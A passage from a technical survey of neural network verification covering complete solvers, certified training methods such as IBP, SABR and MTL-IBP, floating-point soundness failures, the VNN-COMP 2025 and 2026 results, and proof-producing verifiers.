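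Exact analysis with split star sets also examines all the cases. nnenum uses this method for ReLU networks but first tries coarser enclosures, including zonotopes, and splits a set only when these are inconclusive.

Exact analysis can also return every input that violates a property such as y ≤ 1.9, whereas branch and bound stops at one counterexample. Here the violating inputs are those with x1 > 0.95 and |x2| ≤ x1, together with two small triangles near the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1). According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV can compute and draw such sets.

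### Sigmoid, softmax and attention

The argument also applies to max-pooling, which is piecewise linear like ReLU but needs more cases per split. It doesn't apply to smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which is still curved on every piece however many times its input range is split.

The network σ(x) + σ(−x), where σ is the sigmoid and x lies in [−1, 1], always outputs exactly 1. On any piece of the input range, the upper line for one of the two neurons lies above its curve for some inputs, so the upper bound on the sum stays above 1. If the range is cut at 0, the error on a piece of width w can reach about 0.012·w². Eight pieces of width 0.25 are therefore enough to prove that the sum is at most 1.001, but no finite number of pieces is enough to prove that it is at most 1. Input splitting had the same problem with y ≤ 2.

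GenBaB extends branch and bound to such functions. It divides a neuron's input range at a chosen point, which need not be 0, and computes new linear bounds on each side. It can also split the inputs of operations with several arguments, such as the products in attention layers. Softmax inside an attention layer needs the same treatment, although the verifier can leave out a softmax at the end of a classifier. Under the same conditions as input splitting, such a method can prove any true specification with a positive margin, which is a weaker guarantee than completeness for ReLU networks. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the PyRAT team accordingly claims completeness only for ReLU-based networks.

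Delta-completeness states this kind of guarantee precisely. A delta-complete solver takes a small tolerance δ and returns either "unsat" or "delta-sat". "Unsat" proves the specification. "Delta-sat" means only that a counterexample exists if the constraints are loosened by δ. For σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1 and δ = 0.001, the solver may return "delta-sat" although the specification is true. If the limit is raised to 1.01, it must return "unsat", because even the loosened query has no solution. In exact arithmetic, the solver's proofs are therefore reliable, but its counterexamples have to be checked by running the network. It is still unknown whether any algorithm can decide all specifications for sigmoid networks exactly. The question is connected to an old open problem about real arithmetic with the exponential function.

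### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN added a technique called Clip-and-Verify. It uses linear bounds to cut away inputs that can't be counterexamples, even when the bounds are too loose to prove the whole case. In the running example, the linear bound is y ≤ x1 + 2. An input with y > 2.5 must therefore have x1 > 0.5, and the solver can discard the rest of the box. On the remaining part, x1 lies in [0.5, 1], so the input of each hidden neuron lies in [−0.5, 2], and the new upper lines give

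y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves y ≤ 2.5 without splitting. For y ≤ 2, each round halves the distance between the left edge of the box and x1 = 1, so clipping alone never finishes and the solver still has to split neurons. The developers of α,β-CROWN told Kaulen and colleagues that clipping reduced the problem size and the running time by more than half when they verified stability proofs for neural controllers. CORA has a related procedure that repeatedly encloses the set of inputs that could violate the specification.

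Some complete solvers also use plain boxes. Agate, an early-stage entrant in the 2026 competition, runs IBP with input splitting in parallel with an attack that searches for counterexamples, usually both on a GPU. Another new entrant, Bright, combines case splitting with fast linear bounds and can solve some of the cases with an integer program.

The newcomer vibecheck finished second in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines zonotopes, star sets, integer programming, optimised slopes and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. Its developers describe the GPU solver as "maybe new".

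## Training networks so that boxes can verify them

The methods so far take a network's weights as given. Certified training instead chooses the weights so that a verifier can prove the network robust. Plain boxes can prove very little about an ordinarily trained image classifier, but after certified training they can prove almost as much as an exact solver.

### A loss on the worst-case scores

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For an input with correct class t, this is

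CE = ln(1 + Σ exp(score j − score t)),

where the sum runs over the other classes j. The loss is close to 0 when class t leads by a wide margin.

Ideally, training a robust network would minimize the largest loss over all allowed inputs around each training image. Computing that maximum exactly takes too long, so training methods estimate it. Adversarial training follows the gradient to an input with high loss and uses that loss as the estimate, which can be lower than the true maximum but never higher. Gowal and colleagues give an example in which a gradient-based attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no misclassified input around a handwritten 8, but an exhaustive search found one that the network labels a 2.

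IBP gives an estimate that is never too low. The training program places a box of radius ε around the image, passes it through the network and forms the worst-case scores, which are the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. The cross-entropy of these scores is at least as high as the loss at any allowed input. Gowal and colleagues combine it with the ordinary loss:

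L = κ · CE(scores at the image) + (1 − κ) · CE(worst-case scores).

The running example becomes a small classifier if class A has the fixed score 2.5 and class B has the score y. Class A is correct at the training input (0, 0), where y = 0, so the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^−2.5) = 0.08. The true maximum of y on the box is 2, which gives a loss of 0.47, while IBP's bound of 4 gives 1.70. With κ = 1/2, L is the average of the ordinary loss and the IBP loss, 0.89.

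Mirman, Gehr and Vechev had already trained networks on bounds of this kind in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced DiffAI. Gowal and colleagues changed the loss function, merged the last layer with the specification as described earlier, and added a schedule for ε and κ.

### Raising the perturbation slowly

In a network with random initial weights, IBP's intervals can be hundreds of times too wide, so the worst-case scores contain almost no information about the image. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0, where the worst-case scores equal the ordinary ones, and raise ε gradually. Over the same steps they lower κ from 1 to 1/2 or 0, whichever works better. For MNIST, they train for 60,000 steps. The first 2,000 are ordinary training, and ε and κ change over the next 10,000. For CIFAR-10, ε and κ change over 50,000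 of the 100,000 steps.

The schedule for ε is essential. Without it, no network trained on MNIST at ε = 0.4 got above 11.35% accuracy, which a network would get by always answering 1. The other changes matter less. Merging the last layer and switching to cross-entropy loss together lowered the error bound by 5.15 percentage points for the smallest network, and by less for larger networks. Training with a larger ε than the specification requires also helps. The best MNIST network for ε = 0.3 was trained with ε = 0.4.

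The next table gives the results as accuracies. Gowal and colleagues computed the last column by running an integer program for up to ten minutes per image and using a linear program if it timed out.

| Dataset and ε | Standard accuracy | Certified by IBP alone | Certified by the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.34% | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.16% | 44.12% | 50.02% |
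| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49% | 31.56% | 32.04% |

In three of the four rows, the solver adds less than one percentage point to what a single IBP pass proves. Training for verification lowers standard accuracy. An ordinarily trained network in the same experiments classified 83.34% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

IBP training is fast. On the smallest MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with adversarial training and two minutes with a method by Wong and colleagues that uses the dual of a linear program. This speed let Gowal and colleagues train a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 they certified 6.13% of the images. That is far better than the 0.1% a network would get by always giving the same answer, but the network's standard accuracy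 was only 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for ordinary training.

### How the weights change

Suppose that training can adjust one weight c in the running example, so that

y = ReLU(x1 + c·x2) + ReLU(x1 − c·x2).

The original network has c = 1. For every c between 0 and 1, the true maximum of y is 2 and the output at (0, 0) is 0, so neither the ordinary loss nor the true worst-case loss depends on c. But IBP's upper bound is 2 + 2c, so gradient descent on the IBP loss shrinks c.

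| c | IBP bound on y | Linear bound on y | True maximum | IBP loss | Output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.70 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.47 | 0 |

Once c is down to 0.25, IBP can prove y ≤ 2.5. However, the network was already robust at c = 1, and training made it less sensitive to x2 only to make the box bound tight enough for the proof. At c = 0 the network's output doesn't depend on x2 at all, so it can no longer learn a class that does.

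Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) analysed this effect in general in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They define tightness as the width of the smallest possible output box divided by the width of IBP's box, so a value of 1 means IBP is exact. Most of their theory concerns networks without activations, where both widths have simple formulas. Without its ReLUs, the network above computes 2·x1 and has tightness 1/(1 + c), which rises from 1/2 to 1 as c falls from 1 to 0.

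For two layers, they prove that IBP is exact on every box only if all paths between the same input and output have weights of the same sign, ignoring zeros. Each path goes through one hidden neuron, and its weight is the product of the two weights along it. In the running example, x2 reaches y by one path with weight c and another with weight −c, which cancel in the network but not in the box.

If no weights are zero, this condition greatly limits what the network can compute. Suppose brightening either of two pixels raises the score for the digit 7. Then brightening them must either raise the score for 1 in both cases or lower it in both cases. With ten inputs and ten outputs, there are 100 effects of an input on an output, and training can freely choose the signs of only 19. Zero weights relax the condition by removing paths, which may be why Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer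 filters of their IBP-trained networks were extremely sparse. They took this as a sign that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity, and recommended larger networks to compensate.

For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measure tightness around one input at a time, with boxes so small that no neuron switches. In their experiments, IBP training raised tightness almost to 1, while training methods that don't use IBP barely raised it. Those other methods produced networks that were more accurate but less robust. Making networks wider improved the best certified accuracy, but making them deeper did not. They conclude that IBP training increases robustness by increasing tightness and that this reduces standard accuracy, although a network can be robust without being tight. The running example with c = 1 is robust but not tight.

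### Why looser bounds train better

In practice, training with a tighter method than IBP usually gives worse networks, even though one would expect better ones because a tighter method would not force c down so far. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares five methods, using each one to train networks and then to certify those same networks. The tightness score in the table, which is separate from the ratio above, is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε for one ordinarily trained MNIST network, so a higher score means a tighter method.

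| Training method | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN with IBP in the hidden layers | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

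A strictly tighter method can certify every image that a looser one can on the same network, so with a perfect optimiser, training with the tighter method would never give lower certified accuracy. Symbolic intervals are strictly tighter than IBP but still did worse, so the paradox must come from the search for good weights. Jovanović and colleagues explain it by two properties of the loss that gradient descent minimises.

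One is continuity. For example, a network might output ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and a trainable constant w. For w up to 1, the true minimum is 1, which IBP finds. The version of CROWN used in the paper picks the slope of its lower line by DeepPoly's rule. At w = 0, the rule gives slope 0 and the exact lower bound of 1. Just above w = 0, it switches to slope 1 and the bound drops to about 0. A gradient computed at w = 0 or below does not reflect this drop.

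The bounds from symbolic intervals jump when a neuron becomes stable. Suppose a network takes an input x in [−1, 1] and subtracts one copy of ReLU(x + w) from another, so its output is always 0. While the neurons are unstable, the lower bound is −1 − w, which gets worse as w rises towards 1. At w = 1 both neurons become active, the formulas cancel and the bound jumps from −2 to 0. Gradient descent on the loss lowers w, moving it away from the values where the bound is exact.

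The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If we shift the first-layer weights by an amount δ along a fixed direction, IBP's output bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN use lines with slope u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on δ, and each further layer builds new ratios from the old ones, so the result is a ratio of polynomials. For three hidden layers of 100 neurons, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of 18 million on the degree of these polynomials. They also test the effect on a randomly initialised network by adjusting the first-layer weights to raise the lower bound on one output. DeepZ's bound bends sharply as the weights change, and the search gets stuck at a poor solution, while the search with IBP's bound reaches a better one.

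The table alone can't separate these causes, because the five methods differ in many ways. A second experiment, by Jovanović and colleagues, is more convincing evidence that both tightness and continuity matter. They widened IBP's intervals before every ReLU by a fixed 1 at each end, and certified accuracy on MNIST fell from about 86% to 80.0%. They then let the extra width vary between 0 and 1 in a sawtooth pattern as the interval's ends moved, which made the intervals tighter than the fixed widening did. With one jump per unit, certified accuracy was slightly higher, at 81.8%. With 1,000 jumps per unit, it fell to an average of 57.0% over four runs, which varied widely.

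They also tried to repair the tighter methods by changing their bounding lines. Fixing one property usually made another worse, and none of the repaired methods beat IBP.

The paradox has exceptions, in which training with tighter bounds works as well as IBP or better. CROWN-IBP starts training with linear bounds in the last layer, gradually shifts to pure IBP, and often beats IBP alone. Tighter bounds also compare better with IBP when perturbations are small. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Wong and colleagues' dual method tied with IBP in tests by Gowal and colleagues. The dual method's best published result, which used a different network, was about four points higher.

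### SABR and MTL-IBP

IBP overestimates the worst-case loss, which makes the trained network less accurate, while attacks underestimate it, which leaves the network hard to verify. According to Mao and colleagues, all the leading methods by 2023 combined the two.

SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues introduced in 2022, propagates a smaller box. It first runs an attack, then places the smaller box around the input the attack found, shifting it if necessary to keep it inside the allowed box. In the running example, an attack might find (1, 0). With a radius of 0.1, the smaller box is centred at (0.9, 0), and IBP bounds y by 2.2 on it.

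MTL-IBP keeps the full box but gives it less weight. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, add the two losses:

L = (1 − α) · CE(scores at the attacked input) + α · CE(worst-case scores from IBP).

The weight α can be small. For example, one of the vision transformers in the 2026 competition was trained with a weight of 0.01 on its IBP loss.

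| Estimate for the running example | Largest y it uses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 2 | 0.47 |
| SABR, radius 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 2 and 4, mixed | 0.60 |
| IBP | 4 | 1.70 |

Both methods also penalize the weight c less. SABR's bound is 2 + 0.2c, so it falls only a tenth as fast as IBP's when c shrinks. This agrees with the experiments of Mao and colleagues, where such methods raised tightness less than plain IBP did but produced networks that performed better overall. How much less depended on the size of the propagated box and the weight of the IBP loss.

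A low loss from SABR or MTL-IBP does not prove that a network is robust. If the attack misses a narrow region of counterexamples, the small box around its result will probably miss it too. A sound verifier therefore has to check the network after training, and plain IBP is often too weak because the weights no longer keep its bounds tight. If training stopped at c = 0.5, IBP's bound on y would be 3, but linear bounds would give 2.5, just enough for the proof. Real networks have many thousands of neurons, and people usually certify them with a complete solver such as α,β-CROWN. This is slow enough that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports running it on cluster machines with four Nvidia H100 GPUs each.

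### Certified accuracy in 2026

Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP for Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark in the 2026 competition. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues published the results. CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified images, giving an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

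| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
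| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it may be the more robust one. The solver left too many images undecided to tell. The 2,994 timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing time. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a major bottleneck, since better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the guarantees in a reasonable time.

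The benchmark contains ten images for each network. Two took α,β-CROWN less than 10 seconds, two took 10 to 100 seconds, three took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three timed out. The competing tools have six hours for all 60 instances, an average of six minutes each, which is less than the limit α,β-CROWN had when it timed out on 18 of them.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by 16 percentage points at 2/255 since the 2018 results of Gowal and colleagues, but by only about 3.5 at 8/255. Better tuning can produce a gain of about 3.5 points. With the same loss, Gowal and colleagues got 28.30% at 8/255 from a short training run with small batches and 32.04% from a much longer run with larger batches. Mao, Balauca and Vechev studied this problem in *CTBench* (2024), a library and benchmark that trains and certifies the competing methods under the same conditions. With careful tuning, almost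 all the methods beat their published results, and the newer methods' advantage over the older ones shrank considerably.

Two papers from 2026 report further progress with distillation, in which a network learns partly by imitating a teacher network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduced CC-Dist, whose teachers are robust to attacks but hard to verify. The paper finds its gains in line with the best from earlier methods, including gains over re-tuned baselines. They require noticeably more computation in training or verification. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* presents AD-CERT and claims the highest certified accuracy among ReLU networks in every setting it tested, while CC-Dist generally has higher standard accuracy.

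SortNet does better than the networks in both papers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and it uses neither ReLU layers nor box training. Its design guarantees that if every pixel changes by at most ε, every class score also changes by at most ε. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, no allowed perturbation can change the label, so an ordinary forward pass is enough for the proof.

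## When a sound method becomes an unsound program

Most of the certified accuracies in the last section came from running a program, and a program can be wrong even when its method is sound. The soundness proofs for boxes, linear bounds and branch and bound all assume exact real numbers. Computers instead use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and so must round most results. The verifier may round its bounds the wrong way. The deployed network also rounds, so its outputs can differ from those of the real-valued network that the proof describes. The verifier may also contain bugs unrelated to rounding.

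### Rounding inside the verifier

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and adds the intervals [1.23, 1.24] and [0.0456, 0.0457]. The exact sum is [1.2756, 1.2857], but neither endpoint fits in three digits. Rounding each endpoint to the nearest available number gives [1.28, 1.29]. This excludes the possible sum 1.2756, so a verifier could wrongly certify that the sum is never below 1.28. Outward rounding moves the lower endpoint down and the upper endpoint up, which gives [1.27, 1.29] and includes every possible sum.

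Real formats keep more digits, about 7 in single precision (32 bits) and 16 in double precision (64 bits), but a network may need millions of operations. Outward rounding widens each interval only slightly, but every step of the verifier has to use it, including those in other people's software.

In the 2025 competition, the developers of PyRAT, the zonotope-based verifier, told Kaulen and colleagues that it maintains floating-point soundness, and they ran it on a machine without a GPU. In 2026 they ran it on a machine with a GPU, and in the report by Ladner and colleagues they claimed soundness only on CPUs. Tsao and Talbot (2026) explain in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that the claim is limited because PyRAT's GPU version relies on PyTorch, a library that doesn't let a program choose the direction of rounding. They also point out that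 some tools round their bounds correctly but then pass undecided cases to an integer programming solver, which may lose the guarantee.

Their own tool, JET, keeps outward rounding throughout the search and runs on a GPU. It treats the network and the negated specification as a list of constraints and uses each constraint in every direction. From x = y + z, for example, it can tighten the interval of x using y and z, or that of y using x and z. This is enough to prove y ≤ 2.5 for the running example without any splitting:

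1. A counterexample needs a1 + a2 > 2.5, where a1 and a2 are the two hidden values. Each is at most 2, so each must be above 0.5.
2. Both neurons are then active, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both above 0.5. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.
3. Now neither hidden value can exceed 1.5, so each must be above 1.
4. With x1 at most 1, this requires x2 to be both above 0 and below 0, which is impossible.

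Plain IBP only runs forwards and stops at the bound of 4. When propagation is inconclusive, JET splits the boxes and propagates again. In Tsao and Talbot's tests, it stopped splitting boxes once they were narrower than 10⁻⁶, so it can return "unknown". Tsao and Talbot describe their results as preliminary, and report that several leading verifiers produced unsound results because they didn't account for rounding.

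### Attacking a verified network

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether such small errors could be exploited. They looked for images that a network misclassifies even though MIPVerify, the integer programming verifier, had declared them safe. They used two small convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, and did not change the weights.

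Jia and Rinard's attack starts from an image around which the network really is robust, and darkens it by multiplying every pixel by the same number. They search for a number at which MIPVerify still reports robustness, but would not if the number were 10⁻⁷ smaller. The allowed image closest to being misclassified is then almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. They find that image by using MIPVerify to search for a counterexample to a slightly stricter specification. They then make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels until rounding errors change the network's classification.

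The last step works because rounding errors behave almost like noise. Changing one pixel by a millionth can change the scores more than it would in exact arithmetic, even if no neuron switches between active and inactive. The errors also depend on how the software computes a convolution, so Jia and Rinard attacked five implementations separately. They used 32 images from each of two datasets, and the attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

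| Convolution software | Successes on digits (of 32) | Successes on CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm, which trades accuracy for speed, was the easiest to attack. In 18 of the successful cases, the network already misclassified the image that MIPVerify returned, before any random changes.

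The experiment shows that a complete verifier can fail on images close to the boundary between robust and non-robust, where it is supposed to be better than an incomplete one. The images were artificially darkened until they had almost no safety margin, so the experiment doesn't suggest that certificates for ordinary images are often wrong. CROWN, which is incomplete, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds left a margin for error.

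That margin disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built such a network, in which a neuron u is never active in exact arithmetic but comes as close to it as possible. The two class scores are u and 0.0000001, so any rounding error that lifts u above that constant changes the label. CROWN merges layers whose neurons are always active into a single matrix, while the deployed network computes those layers one by one and rounds differently. CROWN certified the network as robust, yet the attack succeeded against all five implementations. Multiplying the scores by 10⁷ afterwards makes them look normal.

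Jia and Rinard reject the obvious remedy of proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough, especially if an attacker can rescale the scores. An integer programming solver that uses exact fractions would remove the verifier's own errors, but it would probably be slow, and its proofs would apply only to a network that also uses exact arithmetic.

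They consider quantization more promising because it can make the verifier's arithmetic match the network's. Suppose all activations are multiples of 1/16 and all weights are multiples of 1/64. Every product, and so every sum of products, is then a multiple of 1/1024. If the rounding error of a sum is always below half of this spacing, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, so different software gives identical results.

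### The order of additions

In exact arithmetic, the order in which a neuron adds up its inputs makes no difference. In floating-point arithmetic it can. Single precision represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but above that only even ones for a while. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, because the exact result lies halfway between two available numbers and the usual rule rounds it down here. So

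(2²⁴ + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216, but (1 + 1) + 2²⁴ = 16,777,218.

Most deployed networks don't fix the order of additions. A GPU divides a long sum among many processors, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library, the number of images processed at once, or chance. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds enclose the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they enclose every output the deployed network might produce.

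Their Proposition 6.1 gives conditions under which IBP achieves this for a sum of fixed numbers. With outward rounding, the interval contains the exact sum, whichever order the verifier uses. It also contains the floating-point result that the network would get by adding in the same order, because at each step, adding two intervals that contain the computed values gives an interval that contains their computed sum. So if the deployed network always uses one known order and the verifier follows it with the same precision, IBP is practically sound. If the network could use several orders, the verifier can get a valid lower bound for all of them by using the order with the smallest result, and a valid upper bound by using the order with the largest.

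Outward rounding doesn't guarantee soundness if the verifier adds in an arbitrary order (Proposition 6.2), as the example above proves. A verifier that computes (1 + 1) + 2²⁴ makes no rounding error, so outward rounding doesn't widen its interval, which contains only 16,777,218. But a network that starts with 2²⁴ and adds each 1 in turn gets 16,777,216, which is outside the interval.

Finding the order with the smallest result isn't easy either. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always work. For 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25, it gives 2²⁴ + 6, while adding the small numbers first gives 2²⁴ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. DeepPoly and CROWN reduce to interval arithmetic when they add fixed numbers, so they have the same weakness. DeepZ adds an extra allowance for rounding, but it also fails on a longer sum.

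Szász and colleagues tested real verifiers by hiding a detector in a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. The detector is a neuron that adds fixed numbers, and its result depends on how the computer does arithmetic. One version computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. In the other versions, the result depends on the order of the additions. When a detector fires, the network changes its answers whatever the image, and its accuracy falls to 0.11%.

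The network Order1 misbehaved in five of eight combinations of library, hardware and batch size. In PyTorch on a GPU, it got almost every image wrong when the images were given one at a time, but got 98.11% right in batches of ten. Order2 misbehaved in one combination and Order3 in none, although Order3 would misbehave if a computer added its numbers in certain rare orders.

| Verifier | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
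|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | detected | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed |

"Detected" means the verifier certified none of the 100 test images. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on Order2 to luck, because those verifiers have no theoretical guarantee.

For Order3, a verifier that declares the network robust is right about the real-valued network, in which the detector never fires, and checking the network in exact arithmetic would give the same verdict. The single-precision version of β-CROWN was wrong even about the real-valued network. The network used to test it misbehaves whenever 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 1, as it does in exact arithmetic.

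All of these networks contain planted numbers far larger than ordinary weights. Such networks matter most to anyone verifying a network from an untrusted supplier. For a network trained without tampering, differences in the order of operations usually change the scores only slightly, and the risk is confined to inputs with very small margins. Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the deployed system, such as a fixed order of operations.

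### Bugs and tests with known answers

An ordinary bug can do more damage than rounding. For example, if a programmer applied ReLU's endpoint rule to GELU, the bounds could miss GELU's lowest values, and extra precision would not fix this.

Such errors are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult queries. In the 2023 competition, the solver Marabou reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool had found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

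Zhou and colleagues therefore built queries that are false by design. They chose a random allowed perturbation of an input and trained the network to misclassify it, but only by a small margin, because an attack would easily find a counterexample with a large one. They also trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else. These two aims conflict, and at first training on a new attack kept undoing the effect of training on earlier ones. They solved this by keeping the attacks from several recent rounds of training. They then discarded every query for which a stronger attack found a counterexample. The counterexamples need to be hard to find because most verifiers begin with a quick attack, and if it succeeds, the rest of the program is never tested.

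The resulting benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. The networks include convolutional networks and vision transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. The benchmark also includes ordinary queries, so that developers can't assume every query is false. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. It can only catch false proofs for the kinds of query it contains, so a verifier that passes may still have other bugs.

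SAT ReLU, which Edoardo Manino proposed for the competition, has 100 networks that each encode a random 3-SAT formula. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. One output of each network checks the clauses, and the other is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second output excludes inputs such as 0.5, which caused the error in the original NP-completeness proof. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the correct answers are known and the benchmark can reveal both false proofs and missed violations. The networks have one hidden layer and at most 100 inputs, so they test a smaller part of a verifier than SoundnessBench does.

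### Judging counterexamples

Rounding also complicates checking a reported counterexample by running the network on it. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose one tool proves y ≤ 2 for the running example, while another returns the input (1.00001, 0), where y = 2.00002. The proof is correct, and the input is just outside the allowed box, but a tolerance on the inputs could make it an accepted counterexample.

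The rules for 2026 allow no tolerance on inputs. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime on a CPU, and sort the result into one of three classes:

- If the output also meets the counterexample's conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof is wrong.
- If the output misses them by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't be used against a tool that claimed a proof.
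- Otherwise the counterexample is invalid.

Under these rules, a tool would earn full points for reporting the input (1, 0) as a counterexample to y ≤ 2, because it gives y = 2, which doesn't exceed the limit but is within the tolerance. A tool that proved y ≤ 2 would also earn full points. Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a counterexample that relies on the tolerance no longer counts as evidence against the proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since ONNX Runtime also rounds and another program could give a different result in a borderline case.

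They also published the number of incorrect results in the main track, which had 3,373 queries.

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The numbers combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't rank the tools by soundness. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. The other results fit this explanation, since the organisers accepted 254 of Agate's proofs and none of its counterexamples. The table doesn't show which kind of error occurred for the other tools.

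A tool that is missing from the table may still be unsound, because a false proof normally goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say that future competitions may use the known answers of benchmarks such as SAT ReLU to check results, which suggests that this competition didn't.

SobolBox shows how well an unsound method can do under such rules. It evaluates the network at many points spread evenly over the input box, then searches near the highest and lowest outputs for more extreme ones. If the range it finds doesn't violate the specification, it reports "unsat", which counts as a proof. But a proof needs a range guaranteed to contain every output, and the sampled range may be too small. If the search missed the narrow spike added to the running example in the first section, SobolBox would wrongly report y ≤ 2.5 as proven.

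SobolBox is useful for finding violations, but its developer calls its "unsat" verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", meaning they are not proofs. The organisers accepted 204 of these verdicts and counted only two incorrect results for the tool. An incorrect answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns, so guessing "unsat" gains points overall if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right, or at least not shown to be wrong.

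### Certificates that another program can check

Mature verifiers are large programs written for speed, which makes it hard to prove that they have no bugs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this task commonly intractable. Alternatively, the verifier can output a certificate that records its reasoning, and a much simpler program, the proof checker, can check it, so that only the checker has to be correct.

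*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates to Marabou. They rely on the Farkas lemma, which guarantees that if a system of linear constraints has no solution, multiplying its equations by suitable numbers and adding them up gives a result that contradicts the bounds on the variables. Finding these numbers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

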